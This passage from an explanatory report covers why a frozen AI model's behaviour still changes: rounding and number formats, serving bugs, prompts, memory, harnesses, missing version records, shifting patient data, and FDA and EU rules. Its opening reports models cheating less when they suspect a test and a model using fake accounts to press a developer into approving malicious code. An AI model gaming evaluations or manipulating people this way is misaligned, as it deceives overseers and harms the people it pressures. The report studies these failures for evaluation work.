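A developer who compared the two versions using prompts with the line would conclude that the update had cut cheating from 53% to 7%. Without the line, which gave the model reason to think it was in a test, cheating fell from 57% to 34%, only half the apparent improvement. The result comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

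The same uncertainty affects more serious failures. During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

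A model could pass the whole regression suite for a locked behaviour because it recognises the suite. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, since the 3/n rule bounds the failure rate only in situations the model takes for tests. Comparing hashes avoids this problem because it doesn't require running the model, but it works only for weights the developer has kept fixed.

More realistic tests can reduce the problem. AISI built a test environment that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models considered that they might be in a test much less often there than in Petri, the open-source framework it was based on. AISI also ran summaries of tasks its staff had given to Claude Code in the test environment. If a model suspects a test when given one of these real tasks, something in the environment must be causing the suspicion.

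Developers can also test with real requests, as in shadow running. An agent is harder to test this way than a chatbot because the developer has to block or simulate its actions, and the model may detect that it is in a test when a payment never arrives or a file doesn't change.

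## What can still change around a frozen model

Even if a developer has frozen every weight in a model and the hash still matches the one recorded at the commit, the model may answer the same question differently next month. The operator chooses the machines and software that run the model, the text placed before the user's question, and the tools that act on the answer. All of these can change without any training.

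### The same weights on different machines

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. A computer that keeps three significant digits stores 1000 + 4 as 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1000 + 8, which it stores as 1010. A language model does billions of such sums for each token.

The way a server groups requests affects this rounding, so the answer to one user's question can depend on how busy the service is. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) tested this by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model with 235 billion weights. The temperature was set to 0, which makes the model always choose the most likely token. The 1,000 responses included 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens,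 up to Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Once two answers differ, they tend to differ more as they continue.

The researchers then rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order however many requests it was handling, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. On a smaller model, the fix increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. An operator can therefore get exactly repeatable answers if slower responses are acceptable, but only on the same hardware and software versions.

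The format a computer uses to store numbers can also change a frozen model's output. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. BF16 covers a wider range of sizes but keeps fewer digits, and an operator may run the same model in BF16 on some machines and FP16 on others. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text in the two formats, depending on the model and the benchmark. On one small model, 19% of answers to school mathematics problems switched between right and wrong.

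The format change had less effect on how computer code worked. The same model's programs passed or failed the same tests in 97.6% of cases, although the text matched exactly in only 26.2%. The change would therefore usually break a developer's promise of identical outputs, but rarely a promise of code that works as before.

These differences can be large enough to make a release gate unreliable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of up to 9%. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared. A gate that rejects any loss above 5 points could reject a model identical to the one in use, only because the two ran on different machines.

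### Faults in the serving software

Rounding is a normal part of serving a model, but bugs in the serving software can also change its answers. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the company traced the complaints to three overlapping faults, none of them in the weights. The table also draws on *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a condensed copy of Anthropic's account.

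| Fault | Models and dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September | Worse answers for 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and syntax errors in code |
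| Compiler bug exposed by new code for choosing tokens | Haiku 3.5, late August to 4 September; probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The likeliest token sometimes dropped out of consideration |

The third fault came from a mismatch between number formats. The model computed its probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chips, converted some steps to 32 bits. As a result, different parts of the program ranked different tokens as most likely. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024 and removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug that could make the same prompt work in one request and fail in the next.

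Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The first fault became much more common after a routine load balancing change on 29 August, but nobody immediately linked the change to the rise in complaints. The impact also depended on where customers bought access. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, while on Amazon's cloud service the fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

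A hash check of the weights would have passed throughout, and restoring an older snapshot would not have helped. Anthropic fixed the faults by correcting the routing and rolling back serving code. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use, the only place a fault like the first one shows up. The tests of model identity in the previous section might have detected a change, but they can't distinguish a broken server from a substituted model.

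### Instructions, examples, memory and documents

A service usually combines the user's question with other text, such as a system prompt, worked examples, notes from earlier conversations and retrieved documents. The model processes all of this as a single input, so changing any part can alter the answer. OpenAI relied on this in April 2025 when it edited GPT-4o's system prompt as a stopgap. In peralice's experiment, one added line cut a model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%.

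Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two other changes that, along with the harmful system-prompt instruction, caused problems with Claude Code in spring 2026. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium because long delays had made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained. The other change, on 26 March, was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made the software delete it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

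The instruction, added on 16 April, told Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. It had passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

These changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's staff had been using different builds of Claude Code from the public one. An outside user, Stella Laurenzo, found clearer evidence by auditing 6,852 session files. In those sessions, Claude moved from studying code before changing it towards editing straight away. Anthropic has not confirmed every claim in the audit, but the audit suggests that customers who keep their own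 logs can notice a change the provider's tests miss.

Worked examples in a prompt can help one model more than another. On 15 simulated customer-service tasks, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that adding examples tripled the gap between two Claude models. The set of tasks was small and results varied by about two tasks between trials, so this only hints that a comparison of two versions may depend on the prompt.

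Memory makes a change harder to find, because each user has different saved notes. If a chatbot has saved that one customer is a doctor and another is 14 years old, the same question about medicines may get two different answers from the same weights. A tester with a fresh account would see neither. Retrieved documents can also change answers without changing the weights. If a hospital replaces its dosing guideline, an assistant that looks up the guideline will start recommending the new dose at once. This is much quicker than retraining and usually what the hospital wants, but it also lets anyone who can edit the document change the advice.

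### Tools and agent software

An agent is a model together with a harness (also called a scaffold), the program that runs the model. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness by its control over what the model sees, how its actions take effect and when the work ends. A model that can only draft emails can send them once somebody adds a mail tool to its harness.

A better harness can also raise a model's score on a fixed test. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of solving problems in real software projects, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). The same paper notes that researchers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances in a model.

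More elaborate software isn't reliably better, though. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a model that scored 57.8% in one harness and 52.1% in another that used 65 times as many input tokens. According to the paper, most such comparisons rely on single runs, so some of the difference may be chance. In the paper's own tests, harnesses affected scores, but which one did better depended on the model.

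*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new harness can also change which tasks an agent solves while leaving its total score about the same. This is the same problem as an update that breaks 50 answers and repairs another 50, but here the weights are unchanged. Agreement between harnesses on how models rank ranged from 0.15 on a benchmark of web tasks to 0.85 on one about reproducing research, although the estimates for single benchmarks are very uncertain.

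A locked model's old test results apply only to the harness the testers used. If a model failed every hacking test in 2025, the developer can't assume that the same weights would fail them with the agent software of late 2026. Anyone who releases a model's weights also has to expect others to build better harnesses for it.

### The versioning gap

Ordinary software also depends on many parts that change, so developers use a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every library a program needs. With the lockfile and those libraries, a developer can rebuild last year's program. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI services lack an equivalent, and call this the versioning gap. To close it, an operator would need to be able to identify, reconstruct and restore any past configuration of the whole service, with software that checks whether the parts are compatible.

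The amount of software alone makes this difficult. Cesarano and Monperrus built a typical AI service from 48 open-source projects and found that those projects depend on 11,508 software packages and about 392 million lines of code.

Some parts also depend on each other in ways that no file records. A retrieval system, for instance, uses an embedding model to turn each document into a list of numbers, which it stores in an index. It turns the user's question into numbers the same way and looks for the document with the closest numbers. Suppose the old embedding model gives texts about fever the numbers (1, 0) and texts about rashes (0, 1), and a new one does the reverse. If the operator installs the new model without rebuilding the index, a question about fever will retrieve the leaflet on rashes. The service will report no error and run at its normal speed.

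The gap is widest when a company builds its product on another company's model. The company writes prompts that suit the model, sets its filters around what the model refuses, and tests everything together. If the provider then changes the model, the company can restore its own prompts and filters but not the model they were made for, because the provider doesn't share the weights. Some providers let customers request a dated snapshot, but they still control the serving software and decide when to retire the snapshot.

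A complete version record would have to cover at least the following.

| Part of the service | What the record has to name |
|---|---|
| Model | Hashes of the base weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and each adapter, and the base that each adapter needs |
| Numerical form | Number format, any compression to fewer bits, and the compiled version |
| Serving | Hardware, drivers, inference software, batching method and routing rules |
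| Settings | Temperature and other rules for choosing tokens, reasoning effort and length limits |
| Instructions | System prompt, prompt templates and worked examples |
| Context | Snapshot of the documents, the index and its embedding model, saved memories, and the rules for deleting old context |
| Tools | Harness version, tool descriptions, permissions and the versions of outside services |
| Filters | Rules that block or rewrite inputs and outputs |
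| Release tests | The tests, their pass marks and the results |

The operator also needs to attach the relevant version numbers to each answer. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a service whose quality falls in the same two weeks that its staff rebuild the document index, tighten a filter and edit the system prompt. Unless the logs record which versions produced each answer, the staff can't tell which change caused the decline.

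A record is enough to restore the service only if someone has kept every item it lists, and some items, such as a live web search, can't be kept. Customers can't store the provider's model either, so Cesarano and Monperrus propose contracts in which the provider commits cryptographically to a particular snapshot. A customer could then hold the provider to that version.

### When the inputs change

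Even if an operator could freeze everything in that table, the model would still receive new inputs, which can make it less useful. For example, a model might catch 80% of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and wrongly flag 10% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, it raises 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 47% of its alerts are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 have sepsis, it raises 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so about 7% are right. Doctors would then have good reason to ignore the alerts, even though the model's error rates for patients with and without sepsis haven't changed.

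One well-documented case is a sepsis model from Epic, which supplies records software to hospitals. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Part of the gap in AUC probably comes from a different definition of sepsis, so the figures don't isolate the effect of new patients, but they do show that a developer's accuracy figure may not carry over to another hospital.

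The patients then changed with the arrival of COVID-19. In a second study, of 24 US hospitals, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases with the three weeks after. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The researchers didn't check how many alerts were correct, and some of the increase must reflect sicker patients. But the University of Michigan's hospital found so many of the alerts spurious that it switched the model off in April 2020.

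No lock could have prevented this, and rolling back to an earlier version would have helped only if that version happened to suit the new patients better. The hospital needed to notice the change and either stop using the model or adapt it. A lock can make matters worse if it delays that adaptation.

### How regulators treat locked and changing models

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has had to decide how much a medical product may change after approval, distinguishes between locked and adaptive algorithms. MedDeviceGuide, an industry guide, describes a locked algorithm as one that always gives the same output for the same input, and an adaptive algorithm as one that changes its behaviour in response to new data from use. The definition of "locked" works well for an image classifier with fixed weights and a fixed threshold. A language model on an ordinary server wouldn't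 meet it even if nobody ever trained the model again, as the 80 answers about Feynman show.

Strict locking would mean going back to the FDA for permission to make each significant improvement. The agency therefore suggested an alternative in 2019, according to Healthcare Dive, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in advance, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three parts:

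1. a description of the planned changes
2. the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
3. an assessment of their effects

The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. For example, a plan might allow a company to retrain a scan reader on images from a new machine, provided that the reader's accuracy stays above a stated level. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, an approved device must remain safe and effective after the change, and plans include performance requirements and rules on labelling or notifying users. RAPS (2024) reported that the final guidance, first issued in December 2024, added a section on version control.

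Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a study of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. For 83% of those devices, the manufacturer reported how it would develop and test changes, and for 74%, it reported how it would tell users. The researchers could not say why so few companies had used the plans.

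The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices and software for hiring or credit decisions. Before selling such a system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on accuracy, human oversight and other matters. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment and included in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications.

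This definition covers the whole system, so a change can be substantial even if the weights stay the same. The Act's preamble gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example. A new system prompt or harness could qualify too, if it affected compliance. By contrast, under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a model provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Changing the harness uses no training computation, so it would not meet that test however much it changed the model's behavior.

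| | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| What has to stay fixed | The intended use, and whatever the plan doesn't allow the manufacturer to change | The intended purpose, and compliance with the Act's requirements |
| What the company has to test | Each planned change, by the methods in the plan | The system before sale and after any substantial modification, with monitoring throughout its life |
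| What has to be reversible | The three recommended parts don't include a separate rollback plan, though the methods for introducing changes could contain one | People overseeing the system must be able to override or reverse its output and to stop it; the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules |

The EU's requirement to make outputs reversible covers harm that rolling back a model does not undo. For example, an employee who can reverse the model's decisions can still grant a loan that it wrongly refused.

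Under the Act's original timetable, these requirements were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Both systems assume that the manufacturer knows what will change, but with generative AI it may not. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that such devices may change through updates to the underlying model, which often belongs to another company. The FDA published a discussion paper on these devices in August 2026, and Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* reports that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion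 Paper* (2026) points out that the discussion paper isn't guidance and proposes no change of policy. There is also little practice to learn from, since MedTech Dive reported around the same time that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A manufacturer can plan changes to its own prompts, documents and tests in advance, but if its supplier replaces the model without warning, it has to work out afterwards whether the device is still the one that was approved.
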